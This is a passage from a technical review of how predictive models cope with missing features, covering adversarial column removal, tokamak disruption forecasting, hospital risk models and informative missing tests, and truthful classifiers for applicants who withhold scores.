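Filling a column with its average, zero, removes its contribution, so losing a set S of columns raises the error by the sum of ρⱼ² over S. Losing a column with a correlation of 0.6 therefore raises the error nine times as much as losing one with a correlation of 0.2. This rule fails for real columns because they overlap, and losing a redundant column may raise the error only slightly even if its correlation is high.

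Correlation also misses columns that matter in a curved way or in combination with others. Electricity prices might be high in the morning and evening and low at noon and at night, in which case the hour would predict the price well without any straight-line trend. The benchmark's electricity dataset, with eight columns, has a clear example of such a mismatch. XGBoost's ROC-AUC was 0.913 on complete data:

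| Column removed, by its correlation with the outcome | XGBoost's ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| 0.379 (highest) | 0.480 |
| 0.334 (second highest) | 0.911 |
| −0.006 (closest to zero) | 0.818 |

An attacker without access to the model can compute correlations from similar public data. On this dataset, that would be enough to find the most damaging column to remove, but it would give the wrong second column. Removing the first makes XGBoost slightly worse than a coin toss. An attacker who can query the model does better by removing each column in turn, which takes eight trials. A defender can run the same test first, and can also try all 255 combinations of the eight columns.

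Cheng and colleagues compared their ranking with three other measures of importance and found agreement scores between 0.49 and 0.61, where 1 is perfect. They report this as high agreement, but at those scores the rankings typically put about one in every four or five pairs of columns in the opposite order. That is good enough for describing a trend across datasets, but a defender deciding which sensor to duplicate needs results from the model in use.

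Random removal understates the damage an attacker could do, as it did with the lopsided spam filter. Removing one of the eight columns at random lowers XGBoost's ROC-AUC by 0.07 on average, while removing the one whose loss does the most damage lowers it by 0.43. Removing the most relevant columns first is closer to an attack, but it is weaker than FDROP's adversary because it uses the same order for every row and every model.

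### Foundation models for tables

TabPFN is a neural network trained once on many artificial datasets. For a new task, it takes the labelled training table as part of its input and predicts new rows without further training. Researchers call such models *tabular foundation models*.

Cheng and colleagues ran the second version, TabPFN v2, on the same benchmark. Its two-class accuracy fell from 0.852 to 0.809 with 20% of columns removed, and to 0.635 with 60% removed. They conclude that it is especially vulnerable to lost columns, but their figures only partly support this. Accuracy fell less for CatBoost and the basic neural network, but it fell more for XGBoost, to 0.581. On tasks that involved predicting a number, removing 60% of columns raised TabPFN v2's error by 0.256, compared with 0.840 for XGBoost.

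Much of the work since then has tested other disturbances. *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026) found TabPFN stable when irrelevant or correlated columns were present, and *Architecture Alignment With Sparse Priors in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) found almost no loss from added columns in versions 2, 2.5 and 3. Neither result shows how well the models cope without useful columns. *Nearly Optimal Bayesian Inference for Structural Missingness* (2026) comes closer to testing this. It found that when values were missing completely at random, TabPFN was about as accurate as a method designed to handle missing values. *End-to-End Compression for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) used the single-column test from *TabFSBench* and found that a model working from a compressed training table ranked about as well as one with the full table. It recommends including more missing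 values in the artificial training data.

Models like TabPFN read the training table each time they run, so a user who knows that a column is missing can delete it from that table too and run the model again, instead of filling the column with averages. This has much the same effect as retraining on the remaining columns, and it avoids the millions of separate models that the wind forecasters would have needed. But the user has to notice that the column is missing and still have the training table.

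### Sensors that fail at the worst moment

The event that a model should predict may destroy the model's input data, whereas random removal assumes that data is equally likely to be lost at any moment. Gupta (2026), in *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models*, studied this problem in a *tokamak*, a machine that uses magnetic fields to confine plasma, the extremely hot gas needed for nuclear fusion. In a *disruption*, control of the plasma fails and its energy hits the walls within milliseconds. The heat and electromagnetic pulses can disable sensors, so readings may be lost when operators most need a warning.

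The data came from MAST, a British tokamak that ran until 2013. Each model received 150 milliseconds of readings from 18 signals and predicted the electric current in the plasma 100 milliseconds later. A sharp fall in the predicted current set off an alarm. Gupta trained the models on 200 plasma pulses and tested them on 50 others under six kinds of failure, setting lost readings to zero:

1. Random readings disappear (10%, 25% or 50% of them).
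2. One, three or six whole signals go dead.
3. Each of eight types of sensor fails in turn.
4. All signals drop out for 20%, 40% or 60% of the window, at its start, at its end or at a random point.
5. A group of related sensors fails together.
6. The last 10%, 25% or 50% of the window disappears, just before the moment of interest.

XGBoost used 142 summary statistics, such as each signal's average and slope. The other three models were neural networks that took the signals as time series. An LSTM processes the time steps in order, a transformer weighs them all together, and a convolutional network detects local patterns.

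| Model | Rise in error, half of readings lost at random | Largest rise in error, end of window lost | Disruptions detected, complete data | Average warning, complete data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 145% | 37% | 20 of 50 | 13.1 ms |
| LSTM | 57% | 212% | 26 of 50 | 15.2 ms |
| Transformer | 85% | 205% | 24 of 50 | 13.2 ms |
| Convolutional network | 201% | 168% | 30 of 50 | 12.6 ms |

The LSTM performed best when readings were missing at random and worst when they were missing from the end of the window. Removing the first 60% of the window did not change its error, because it relied on the latest readings. XGBoost's good result with the end of the window missing is less certain, because Gupta simulated that gap by altering only a few of the summary statistics, which probably understates the damage.

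With the last quarter of the window missing, the LSTM detected none of the 50 disruptions, the transformer 4, and the convolutional network 23. Even on complete data, the warning times were far shorter than the 50 to 100 milliseconds a safe shutdown requires.

Filling the gap with training averages then raised the LSTM's detections from none to all 50, but it made predictions of the current less accurate in the tests with half the window missing. Gupta explains that the zeros had hidden the fall in current. This can't be the whole explanation, because the LSTM detected only 26 disruptions with complete data, and training averages add no information about the other 24. The filled values alone may have set off the alarm. Every test pulse ended in a disruption, so an alarm that always sounded would also detect all 50, and the experiment cannot measure false alarms. Gupta also tuned the alarm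 threshold on the test pulses and trained each model only once.

The timing of the failures is also uncertain. In the 300 real pulses Gupta examined, the long gaps came mostly at the start, because two instruments waited for the same late trigger. Tokamak specialists told Gupta that on other machines, sensors more often fail after a disruption has begun. Failure just before a disruption is a plausible danger, but these records do not show how common it is. Sensors did fail together in these pulses, with the two instruments missing the same share of readings in every pulse, to four decimal places.

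Losing the plasma current signal raised the LSTM's error by 140%, more than losing any other type of sensor. The data included other magnetic sensors from which the current could be calculated, but the models had not learned to use them as a substitute. Engineers at Alcator C-Mod, another tokamak, calculated the current this way when their main current sensor failed, and detected as many disruptions as before.

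### Designing a removal test

The choice of test data can make a method look robust. Ferrini, Lachi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GNNs and Missing Features*, criticise tests of *graph neural networks*, which predict something about each item in a network from its own features and those of its neighbours. Three standard test sets consist of research papers linked by citations, with features that record which words each paper contains. Between 90% and 99% of the entries are zero, so random deletion mostly removes zeros. All the methods stayed accurate until about 85% to 90% of the data was missing. On denser data from air sensors, electrical sensors and patients, many lost accuracy with much less data missing.

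Ferrini and colleagues support this with a theorem. For n items with d yes-or-no features each, deleting entries at random with probability μ destroys at most

n·d·μ·h(s)

bits of information about the labels. Here s is the expected share of zeros, and h(s) = −s log₂ s − (1 − s) log₂(1 − s) measures how unpredictable an entry is. At s = 0.5 an entry holds one bit, and at s = 0.99 only about 0.08. The bound is very loose, however. For the 3,327 papers of the CiteSeer dataset, with 3,703 features each, it allows a loss of over 400,000 bits at μ = 0.5, while the labels would hold only about 10,000 bits even with eight equally common classes. The experiments are much stronger evidence than the theorem.

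The reason values are missing also matters. Ferrini and colleagues ran tests in which values were more likely to be deleted if they were in informative columns, were extreme, or were typical of a class. On their artificial dataset, the GOODIE method ranked first under uniform random deletion, with a score of 0.77 averaged over deletion rates, but its score fell to 0.59 when values typical of a class were more likely to be missing. They also changed the deletion mechanism between training and use. Models trained with half of the values missing, mostly extreme ones, often did worse on data with a quarter of the values missing at random than on data with half missing in the same way as in training. A simple baseline that fills gaps with zeros and marks where they were performed well across these tests.

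*One Pipeline, Many Transformers* (2025) introduces a benchmark with 42 tabular datasets and 11 patterns of missing values. In nine of the patterns, whether a value is missing depends on unobserved values. The benchmark tests methods for filling in missing values, but a developer could use the same patterns to test a model's predictions.

Tests should also remove columns together if they tend to fail together. Cheng and colleagues built a version of their heart disease dataset in which a patient without an electrocardiogram loses both columns that come from it, and a patient without an exercise test loses two others. Removing two of the 11 columns at random would have only a 2 in 55 chance of producing one of these pairs. Multimodal models should be tested the same way, since a failed camera removes every pixel at once.

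Removing every column is a useful check on the test, because a model that can't tell cases apart should score no better than a constant answer. In *TabFSBench*, a 118-column dataset of business listings fails this check. With all columns removed, several neural networks fell to 71.3%, the score of a constant answer, but the three tree models still scored between 87% and 89%, so some information must have reached them.

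The same check casts doubt on a promising defence that uses language models to write rules for rebuilding lost columns. Cheng and colleagues tested two tools that do this, CAAFE and OcTree. With all the original columns removed, the tools raised CatBoost's accuracy from 46% to 83%. No rule can distinguish one patient or customer from another when every row is empty, so the tools must have rebuilt the columns from data that the test was supposed to have removed.

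## Hospital risk models when tests were not done

Hospitals use risk models to estimate which patients will develop sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), deteriorate or die. The models rely heavily on laboratory results, but most patients have had only a few of the possible tests. *TabFSBench* removed columns at random or in a fixed order. In a hospital, doctors order tests when they are worried, so a value is often missing because a doctor saw no reason to order the test. The gaps in a record therefore partly reflect the doctor's judgement, which can draw on things the record leaves out, such as how the patient looks.

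### What an order reveals

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured this effect in all 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals within a year. For each of 272 kinds of test, they asked whether the mere presence of an order predicted survival three years later, after adjusting for age, sex and race. It did for 233 of them (86%). Patients who had the test were more likely to die for 211 of these tests and less likely to die for the other 22, which included cholesterol tests and others typical of routine check-ups.

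A white blood cell count can point to infection, among other things. About a third of the patients had one during the year, and 92.9% of these were alive three years later, compared with about 96.1% of the rest. With age, sex and race held equal, the odds of death were still 45% higher for patients with a count. The circumstances of the test could matter more than its result:

| White blood cell count | When the patient had the test | Alive after three years |
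|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 a.m. | 85.4% |
| Too low | 4 p.m. | 93.0% |
| Too high | 4 p.m. | 91.4% |
| Normal | Less than a day after the last count | 78.9% |
| Too low | At least a year after the last count | 97.4% |
| Too high | At least a year after the last count | 95.3% |

Doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night, and they rarely repeat a blood count within a day unless something worries them.

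Agniel and colleagues then compared the predictive value of results and timing for 210 tests that patients had taken at least twice. Timing meant the hour, the weekday and the interval since the previous test. For 174 of these tests, results or timing improved on a prediction from age, sex and race. Timing did better than results for 118 of the 174 (68%). The interval accounts for part of this advantage. In models of a single test, which could not include an interval, the result was the best predictor about as often as the hour was.

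They deliberately kept these models simple, using one kind of test at a time. A model that also included the patient's diagnoses and drugs might gain less from the timing of tests. They also warn that a model built on testing habits might be useful only at the hospitals where it was developed.

In the Bordeaux trauma data in *Prediction with Missing Data*, 147 of 678 patients admitted after high-speed accidents had severe injuries. Among patients with an entry for low blood oxygen, the condition was about equally common in the severely injured (9.1%) and the others (9.0%), so the value was almost no help in telling the two groups apart. A missing entry was much more informative, since 40% of patients without an entry had severe injuries, compared with 18% of those with one. The paper suggests that staff may skip the measurement in patients who look stable, but that would make severe injuries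 less common among patients without an entry. Perhaps staff had less time to record it while treating the worst injuries.

A missing test may also reflect unequal care. *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence* examined MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients, and found more test orders for patients who died in hospital. It also found fewer orders for women, Black patients and publicly insured patients, although the variety of tests was similar. The data cannot show why, but if these patients got fewer tests than their condition called for, a model that treats a missing test as reassuring would underestimate their risk.

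Discarding incomplete records does not avoid the problem, because patients with complete records tend to be sicker. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) compared patients by the health rating that anaesthetists give before an operation. Patients in class 4, who have life-threatening disease, had laboratory results on five times as many days as healthy patients in class 1. *Development and temporal validation of a nomogram for predicting ICU 28-day mortality* describes a sepsis model for which only 911 of 13,717 patients had every predictor. Those 911 had an average organ failure score of 6.3, compared with 4.2 for the rest.

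### The best possible prediction

Let Y be the outcome, and let the pattern M record which features are missing, with a 1 for each missing feature and a 0 for each observed one. The best possible prediction is the expected outcome given the observed values and the pattern:

f*(x_obs, m) = E[Y | X_obs = x_obs, M = m].

For a yes-or-no outcome such as death, this is a probability. No other function of the same information has a lower mean squared error. Statisticians call f* the *Bayes predictor*.

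Each feature is either present or missing, so d features allow up to 2^d patterns. Each pattern leaves a different set of inputs, so f* is a collection of up to 2^d functions. The Bordeaux model had four predictors, of which only age was never missing. The other three allowed eight patterns, and all eight occurred.

*Prediction with Missing Data* contrasts f* with a second target, E[Y | X_obs], which ignores the pattern of missing features. Suppose a model estimates the risk of brain injury, and one of its features is whether the patient takes blood thinners. Patients with a brain injury may be unable to answer. A model that uses the pattern raises its estimate when the answer is missing, while a model with the second target does not treat the missing answer as evidence.

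### A missing test in numbers

Suppose two blood values, x₁ and x₂, are standardised to an average of 0 and a variance of 1. They follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.8, and the outcome is a severity score equal to x₁ + x₂. A patient has x₁ = 2 and no result for x₂, which we assume for now is missing by chance.

Patients with x₁ = 2 have an average x₂ of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, so the best estimate of their score is 2 + 1.6 = 3.6. A fixed model that replaces the missing x₂ with its overall average of 0 estimates 2 + 0 = 2. It underestimates the score by 0.8x₁, so the error is largest for patients with the most abnormal first result.

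*Minimax rate of consistency for linear models with missing values* (2022) gives the general rule for an outcome that is a weighted sum of the features. The best prediction for a pattern m keeps the weights and replaces each missing feature with its expected value:

f*_m(x_obs) = β₀ + β_obs·x_obs + β_mis·E[X_mis | x_obs, m].

Here the β's are the weights for complete data, split into weights for the observed features and weights for the missing ones. The table compares several remedies when half of all patients lack x₂ at random. Conditional imputation fills the gap with the value expected from the patient's other features.

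| Method | Estimate at x₁ = 2 without x₂ | Mean squared error without x₂ | Mean squared error with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed model, average-filling | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Linear model retrained on average-filled data | 3.18 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| The same with a missing marker | 3.18 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Fixed model, conditional imputation | 3.60 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Separate linear model for each pattern | 3.60 | 0.36 | 0 |

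Retraining raises the weight of x₁ to make up for the missing x₂, but this worsens predictions for patients with both results. The marker does not help, because in a linear model it only adds the same constant for every patient without x₂, and the best constant here is zero. These patients need a weight of 1.8 on x₁ instead of 1, which a linear model can learn if the marker multiplied by x₁ is also a feature.

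Now suppose doctors can tell, from signs that are not in the record, whether x₂ is above or below what x₁ suggests, and they order the test only if it is above. At x₁ = 2, the untested patients then have an average x₂ of 1.12, and the best estimate is 3.12. Conditional imputation estimates 4.08 because it learns the relation between the two values from the tested patients, whose average x₂ is 2.08. This time a marker fully corrects the error, since the imputed value is too high by the same 0.96 for every untested patient and the model can subtract a constant.

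### Separate models and the evidence for them

A separate model for each pattern gets both versions of the example right. Saar-Tsechansky and Provost made an early argument for this kind of approach in 2007. Their "reduced models" use only the features available for the case at hand. In their tests, reduced models consistently beat imputation.

A developer can train such a model in two ways. The first uses only patients missing exactly the same features, so the model also captures what those gaps indicate about the patient. The second uses all patients who have the required features and ignores any other features they have, which provides more training data but mixes patients whom doctors tested for different reasons. In the simulations in *Prediction with Missing Data*, the first way came close to the best possible prediction under all five missingness mechanisms, while the second did so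 reliably only when the observed data explained the gaps.

The paper used the Bordeaux data to compare separate models against *multiple imputation*, which fills each gap with several plausible values instead of one. It tested multiple imputation with and without markers. It measured the *Brier score*, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where lower is better.

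| Patients | Number | Separate models | Multiple imputation | Multiple imputation with markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 678 | 0.165 | 0.228 | 0.299 |
| Nothing missing | 424 | 0.129 | 0.229 | 0.298 |
| Oxygen missing | 93 | 0.227 | 0.242 | 0.242 |
| Oxygen and clotting disorder missing | 15 | 0.343 | 0.236 | 0.238 |

Separate models for each pattern of missing features performed better overall but worse on the rarer patterns, where they had few patients to train on. Only two patients lacked all three features.

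This is weak evidence against imputation, however. Giving every patient the average risk of 21.7% would score about 0.170, so both imputation methods did worse than using no model, and the separate models did only slightly better. The imputation methods also did badly on the 424 patients with nothing to impute, which suggests a fault in how the models were built or calibrated, not just poorly chosen values for the gaps. The paper attributes the bad result with markers to the lack of terms that combine markers with other features, the same limitation as in the worked example.

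A linear model may not be enough even within a single pattern of missing features. According to *NeuMiss networks* (2020), the best prediction in a linear model with normally distributed features is linear within each pattern if the missingness is random or depends only on observed values. For other data, it can be nonlinear. *Minimax rate of consistency for linear models with missing values* gives the example of an outcome x₁ + x₂ + x₃ in which x₃ equals x₂ times e^x₁. When x₃ is missing, the best prediction is x₁ + x₂ + x₂e^x₁, which is nonlinear even though the outcome is a sum of the three features.

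### When filling the gaps is optimal

Imputation, or filling in the missing values, would avoid the need for a separate model for every pattern of missing features. In *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?*, Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues (2021) prove that it can also be optimal, even when the filled values are crude. If a sufficiently flexible learning algorithm trains on the filled data, its error approaches the lowest possible as the number of training cases grows. This holds for almost every smooth imputation rule, whatever mechanism causes the values to be missing.

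The proof is geometric. If there are three features, each patient is a point in space with those features as coordinates. Patients with complete data can lie anywhere. If the third feature is missing and a rule calculates it from the other two, all patients with that gap lie on a surface. Patients missing the same two features lie on a curve, and those missing all three share a single point. For almost all filling rules, the surfaces for different patterns of missing features meet only along lines, where there are practically no patients. A patient's position therefore reveals which features were missing, and a flexible model can learn a different rule for each surface.

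In the first version of the worked example, average-filling sets every missing x₂ to exactly 0. A real measurement would almost never be exactly 0, so the model can treat that value as a sign that x₂ is missing. But at x₁ = 2 it then has to predict 3.6 when x₂ is 0 and 2.001 when x₂ is 0.001. Learning such a jump can take an enormous amount of data, and the theorem does not give the amount.

*Simple Imputation Rules for Prediction with Missing Data* (2021) uses a single feature to show how the right filled value depends on which values are missing. If values are missing at random, filling them with the average and then fitting a linear model is enough. If the highest values are missing, a linear model needs a higher filled value. When the highest fifth of a standard normal feature is missing, for example, the right value is 1.4, the average of that fifth. A more flexible model can make up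 for the wrong value, but only with many more training cases.

The theorem also requires the algorithm to learn from filled data, so it does not cover a model trained on complete records and later given averages in place of missing values. It assumes that features are continuous. If a missing yes-or-no entry is filled in as "no", nothing distinguishes it from a true "no", as with the vaccination records that Zhou and colleagues described. Finally, the theorem requires values to be missing in the same pattern in training and in use.

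Conditional imputation with the correct complete-data formula gives the best prediction when the outcome is a weighted sum, but usually not when the outcome is curved. Suppose the outcome is x₁² + x₂², with the same correlation of 0.8, x₁ = 2 and x₂ missing at random. Conditional imputation gives 2² + 1.6² = 6.56. The true average is 6.92, because x₂ varies around 1.6 with a variance of 0.36, which raises the average of its square by the same amount. The best value to fill in therefore depends on the outcome the model has to predict. Here it is about 1.71, although 1.6 is the better guess at x₂ itself.

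Le Morvan and colleagues recommend learning the imputation and the prediction together. In their network, a block called NeuMiss first estimates the missing values from the observed ones. For normally distributed data, exact conditional imputation would need a different matrix calculation for each pattern of missing features. NeuMiss approximates all of these calculations by applying one set of weights repeatedly, using the pattern at each step to switch features on or off. An ordinary neural network then makes the prediction from the result, and training adjusts both parts to reduce the prediction error.

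In simulations with 50 features, half of the values missing and 100,000 training cases, this network beat the other practical methods in every setting. Adding markers made average-filling and conditional imputation much better when a value's absence depended on the value itself. A standard network given perfect conditional imputations, which no real developer has, predicted almost as well as possible, so jumps may matter less in practice than in theory. All the data were artificial and normally distributed, and the training set was about 150 times the size of the Bordeaux dataset. Decision trees did poorly, possibly because the outcomes were smooth curves, which trees approximate badly. This result is weak evidence of how trees would do on hospital records.

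### When the hospital changes its testing

All the methods that learn from missing tests assume that the link between a missing test and the outcome will stay the same. Suppose a simple model predicts death within three years in the Boston hospitals only from whether a patient had a white blood cell test. It predicts a risk of 7.1% for patients who had the test and 3.9% for the others. The hospitals then start testing everyone. The patients are no sicker and 5.0% still die, but the model now predicts 7.1% for all of them. This overstates the average risk by about 40% and no longer separates higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones.

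Adding the result of the count would not fully fix the model. In the original data, 5.7% of patients with a normal count died, but doctors had chosen to test these patients. Most of the newly tested patients would come from the group with a death rate of 3.9%. A model can therefore make errors even with complete data if it learned what a test result implies from patients whose doctors were worried about them.

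Rockenschaub, Xian and colleagues (2024), in *Robust prediction under missingness shifts*, build on a proof by Zhou and colleagues that the best prediction stays the same after a missingness shift if gaps depend only on observed values both before and after it. If gaps depend on anything hidden in either period, the best prediction for a given pattern of missing values may change. In the second version of the worked example, suppose that a laboratory fault starts cancelling tests at random, and doctors' judgement no longer affects which tests are missing. The best estimate without x₂ rises from 3.12 to 3.6, but a model trained before the fault still predicts 3.12. Testing everyone would not make predictions worse in that example, because the score depends only on the two blood values, and knowing whether a doctor ordered the test adds nothing once both are known.

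What hospital staff measure often changes. Rockenschaub and colleagues mention falling costs, as with MRI scans, and new clinical guidelines as reasons. The model can also change what staff measure, for instance if a sepsis warning leads doctors to order more tests. If regulators compared a hospital's deaths with the number a model predicted, and test orders raised that prediction, extra orders would make the hospital look better without helping patients.

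When whether a result was missing depended on unobserved values, neither using nor ignoring the pattern of missing results gave the best possible predictions after that pattern shifted. Rockenschaub and colleagues found that ignoring it helped most when missingness had been highly informative. This makes it difficult to choose a model using old data from the same hospital, because the model that relies most on past testing habits will score best.

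*Prediction with Incomplete Data under Agnostic Mask Distribution Shift* proposes StableMiss, a method that tries to weaken the links a model learns between the features and the pattern of missing values. StableMiss outperformed earlier methods on artificial and real data. But it assumes that the best prediction for each pattern never changes, which, according to Rockenschaub and colleagues, holds in general only if whether a value is missing depends only on observed values.

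Zhou and colleagues offer a correction for records that don't mark missing values. It needs no outcomes from the new period, only the share of non-zero entries for each feature before and after the change. Suppose a feature was non-zero in 60% of old records and is non-zero in 30% of new ones. If the patients are the same and entries vanish at random, half of the entries that would once have been present are now missing. The developer can delete half of the feature's non-zero entries from the old records, so that they resemble the new ones, and retrain the model on them. Deletion doesn't help when the new records have fewer gaps than the old ones, but for linear models they derive a formula that adjusts the weights directly. Neither method works if doctors choose whom to test, because the entries then don't vanish at random.

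### What to do at the bedside

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes a commercial model running in the Mass General Brigham hospitals. The vendor developed it with data from three other health systems, and the hospitals retrained it on about 250,000 of their own patient encounters before using it, so it could learn local testing habits. It scored every adult patient every 15 minutes, though clinicians did not see the scores during the study. Missing entries went into the model as missing, without imputation, except that an empty entry for oxygen treatment counted as breathing room air. This exception makes sense if staff record oxygen only when they give it, but a patient on oxygen whose nurse forgot the entry will look healthier than they are.

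A model's uncertainty estimates can be less reliable for patients with few missing values than for patients overall. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and Shi) studies *conformal prediction*, a method that gives a range of answers meant to contain the true one at a chosen rate. On the intensive-care dataset GOSSIS, the ranges contained the true answer for 90% of patients overall, as intended, but for only 82% of a group with few missing values. Hospitals differ in their patterns of missing data, and using a single setting for all patients hid the shortfall. The paper proposes setting the ranges separately for groups with different amounts of missing data.

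*Prediction with Missing Data* (2026) advises developers to decide before building a model whether its predictions should use the pattern of missing values. If they should, it recommends separate models, trees that treat "missing" as a value of its own, a fixed filling rule with a flexible model, or multiple imputation with markers for missing values. These methods can work under any missingness mechanism that stays the same. If the predictions should not depend on testing habits, it recommends multiple imputation without markers or averaging over the possible missing values, but both need stronger assumptions about why values are missing. Suppliers of a model that relies on imputation must also provide the imputation rule, because a doctor with one patient has no dataset to derive it from.

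Another approach is to choose features that staff can nearly always obtain. *Development and External Validation of Mini PIERSdynamic Model* takes this approach to pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy, in places where laboratory results may be unavailable. The model uses easily accessible predictors, including symptoms that patients report. If a symptom has no new entry, the model uses the last recorded one. Yet even blood pressure was missing in 57% of the development data and 51% of the external validation data.

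## Admissions and credit classifiers when applicants withhold data

People who apply for a loan or a college place often have a reason to mislead a classifier, whereas doctors, whose decisions explain most gaps in hospital records, have little reason to mislead a risk model. Applicants know the missing value, care about the decision and can guess how the classifier treats a blank. Which features are missing therefore depends on the classifier, so if a college changes how it treats blanks, different applicants will leave them.

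Colleges in the United States have traditionally required applicants to take at least one of the two main admissions tests, the SAT and the ACT. Some applicants take both and choose which scores to report. In *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (2021), Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues point out that a college cannot tell whether an applicant took only one test or took both and is hiding a bad score.

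### Two tests and eight kinds of applicant

In one example, each college applicant has at least one of two scores, and each score is either high or low. That makes eight kinds of applicant, all equally common. The college knows from past records what share of each kind it should accept.

| SAT | ACT | Share the college should accept | Best decision if everyone reports all scores | Best decision if applicants can hide scores |
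|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 90% | Accept | Accept |
| High | Low | 70% | Accept | Accept |
| Low | High | 30% | Reject | Reject |
| Low | Low | 10% | Reject | Reject |
| High | None | 60% | Accept | Accept |
| None | High | 60% | Accept | Reject |
| Low | None | 20% | Reject | Reject |
| None | Low | 20% | Reject | Reject |

If everyone reported all their scores, the college would accept each group in which most people are suitable, and it would be wrong about 25% of applicants. But if it accepts applicants who report only a high ACT score, those with a high ACT score and a low SAT score will withhold the SAT score. Then just 45% of the applicants who report only a high ACT score are suitable, and the college's error rises to 30%.

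The college can lower its error to 27.5% by rejecting applicants who report only a high ACT score. It can still accept those who report only a high SAT score, because it would accept them even if they revealed a low ACT score.

The best rule thus accepts everyone with a high SAT score and ignores the ACT. Applicants with only a high ACT score are as likely to be suitable as those with only a high SAT score, but the college rejects them because other applicants could withhold scores.

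The college also has to stick to its rule. If everyone reports in full, 60% of the applicants who report only a high ACT score are suitable, and an admissions officer will be tempted to let them in. Once applicants expect that, they start hiding low SAT scores again.

Withholding scores would not be a problem if everybody had taken both tests. The college could then reject every incomplete application, so all applicants would report both scores.

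### Truthful classifiers

A classifier is *truthful* if reporting more never hurts. Write x → x′ if an applicant with features x can produce the report x′ by leaving some of them out, and let f be 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject". The classifier f is truthful if

f(x) ≥ f(x′) whenever x → x′.

A college can limit its search to truthful classifiers without losing any accuracy. Take any classifier f, and define a new one that gives each applicant the best result they could have obtained from f by hiding features:

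f′(x) = max f(x′) over all x′ with x → x′.

The new classifier f′ admits the same people as the original, but applicants don't need to hide anything. It is truthful because an applicant with more features can make every report available to someone with only some of them. Economists call this kind of argument the *revelation principle*.

A truthful classifier gives applicants no reason to hide data. Any classifier can be replaced by a truthful one that admits the same people, provided that anyone who can hide one feature and then another can also hide both. Krishnaswamy and colleagues show that this can fail otherwise. Suppose that applicants have up to three scores, may hide at most one, and get in only if they report exactly one. Applicants with two scores can hide one and get in, while those with three must report at least two and are rejected. No truthful classifier admits the same people,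 because it would have to accept reports with two scores, and applicants with three would then hide one and get in as well.

It also assumes that applicants know the classifier and choose their best report, but colleges and lenders often keep their rules secret. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, 2025) shows that a decision-maker can make many times more mistakes by hiding its classifier than by publishing it, even though secrecy seems to make gaming harder. In the paper's model, people cannot see the current classifier, so they respond to a weighted average of past ones. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) argues that full disclosure is not always best either, and proposes telling people only a range of possible classifiers. Both papers study people who alter their features and not just withhold them. Secrecy matters less with a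 truthful classifier, because applicants need to know only that it is truthful to safely report everything.

### Three ways to train one

Krishnaswamy and colleagues propose three methods. MINCUT finds the most accurate truthful classifier when the college knows how common each kind of applicant is and what share of each is suitable. It uses a graph with one point for every possible report, plus a start s and an end t. A *cut* splits the points into a group that contains s and a group that contains t, and it costs the total capacity of the edges that lead from the first group to the second. The classifier accepts the reports on t's side. The edges are as follows:

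- An edge from s to each report x has a capacity equal to the share of all applicants who have features x and are unsuitable. Accepting x cuts this edge.
- An edge from x to t has a capacity equal to the share who have features x and are suitable. Rejecting x cuts this edge.
- An edge from x to x′ has infinite capacity whenever x → x′. Cutting it would mean rejecting x but accepting x′, which a truthful classifier must not do.

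The weight of a cut therefore equals the error rate of the matching classifier, so the minimum cut gives the classifier with the lowest error rate, which is 0.275 in the two-test example. Standard algorithms find the minimum cut quickly even in large graphs, whereas trying every labelling of eight reports would take 256 trials, and each further report would double that number.

A real college has data on only a sample of past applicants. If features are exact numbers, hardly any new applicant matches a past one, and MINCUT rejects anyone it cannot match. Grouping the numbers into a few ranges makes matches more common.

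HILL-CLIMBING combines several simpler classifiers and accepts an applicant if any of them does. Each classifier uses a fixed set of features and rejects anyone who doesn't report all of them. Reporting another feature can only add classifiers that might accept, so applicants never gain by withholding one. Krishnaswamy and colleagues prove that every truthful classifier can be written as such a combination. In the two-test example, the best rule needs only one classifier, which accepts applicants with high SAT scores.

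Training updates each member using only the applicants whom all the other members reject, because its decision can't change the outcome for anyone else. The updates continue until the training error stops falling. Each round must classify at least one more training case correctly than the round before, so the process has to end. The proof assumes that every update finds the best possible member, and it doesn't show that the final combination is the best one.

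There is also a bound on how much worse the ensemble can do on new applicants than on the training data. For n members of fixed complexity and m training cases, the bound grows roughly with √(n/m). There are usually far too many subsets of features to use them all, so the developer has to choose some, such as all the subsets of the four most useful features.

Incentive-compatible logistic regression (IC-LR) can use all the features at once. Like ordinary logistic regression, it computes a weighted sum of the features and converts it into a probability. IC-LR also codes every feature so that it is never negative, counts a missing feature as zero, and resets any negative weight to zero after each training step. Leaving out a feature can therefore lower the score but never raise it, so loan applicants, who want a high score, gain nothing by withholding data. The four-word spam filter had no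 negative weights either, but spammers could still benefit from leaving out words because they want a low score.

Some features count against an applicant, such as the number of missed payments. IC-LR would have to ignore such a feature, but the developer can reverse its scale. If ten is the most payments anyone can miss, the new feature is ten minus the number missed. An applicant who hides the record then gets a zero, the same as someone who missed all ten. The developer can also split the number into ranges and make each range a yes-or-no feature with its own weight. This worked better in practice, and it can handle features for which a middle value is best.

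### The price of truthfulness

Krishnaswamy and colleagues tested the methods on four public credit datasets. They balanced each dataset so that giving everyone the same answer would be right half the time, and deleted 20% of the values at random to simulate values missing by chance. In one version, applicants reported everything they had. In the other, a computer worked out the most favourable report for each applicant. The table gives the accuracy with all features, with numeric values sorted into ranges. The ordinary method is logistic regression that fills gaps with the average or the most common value.

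| Dataset | Applicants | Features | Ordinary, full reports | Ordinary, applicants withhold | IC-LR, either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 614 | 15 | 80.9% | 72.3% | 80.5% |
| Germany | 600 | 20 | 65.9% | 55.4% | 65.3% |
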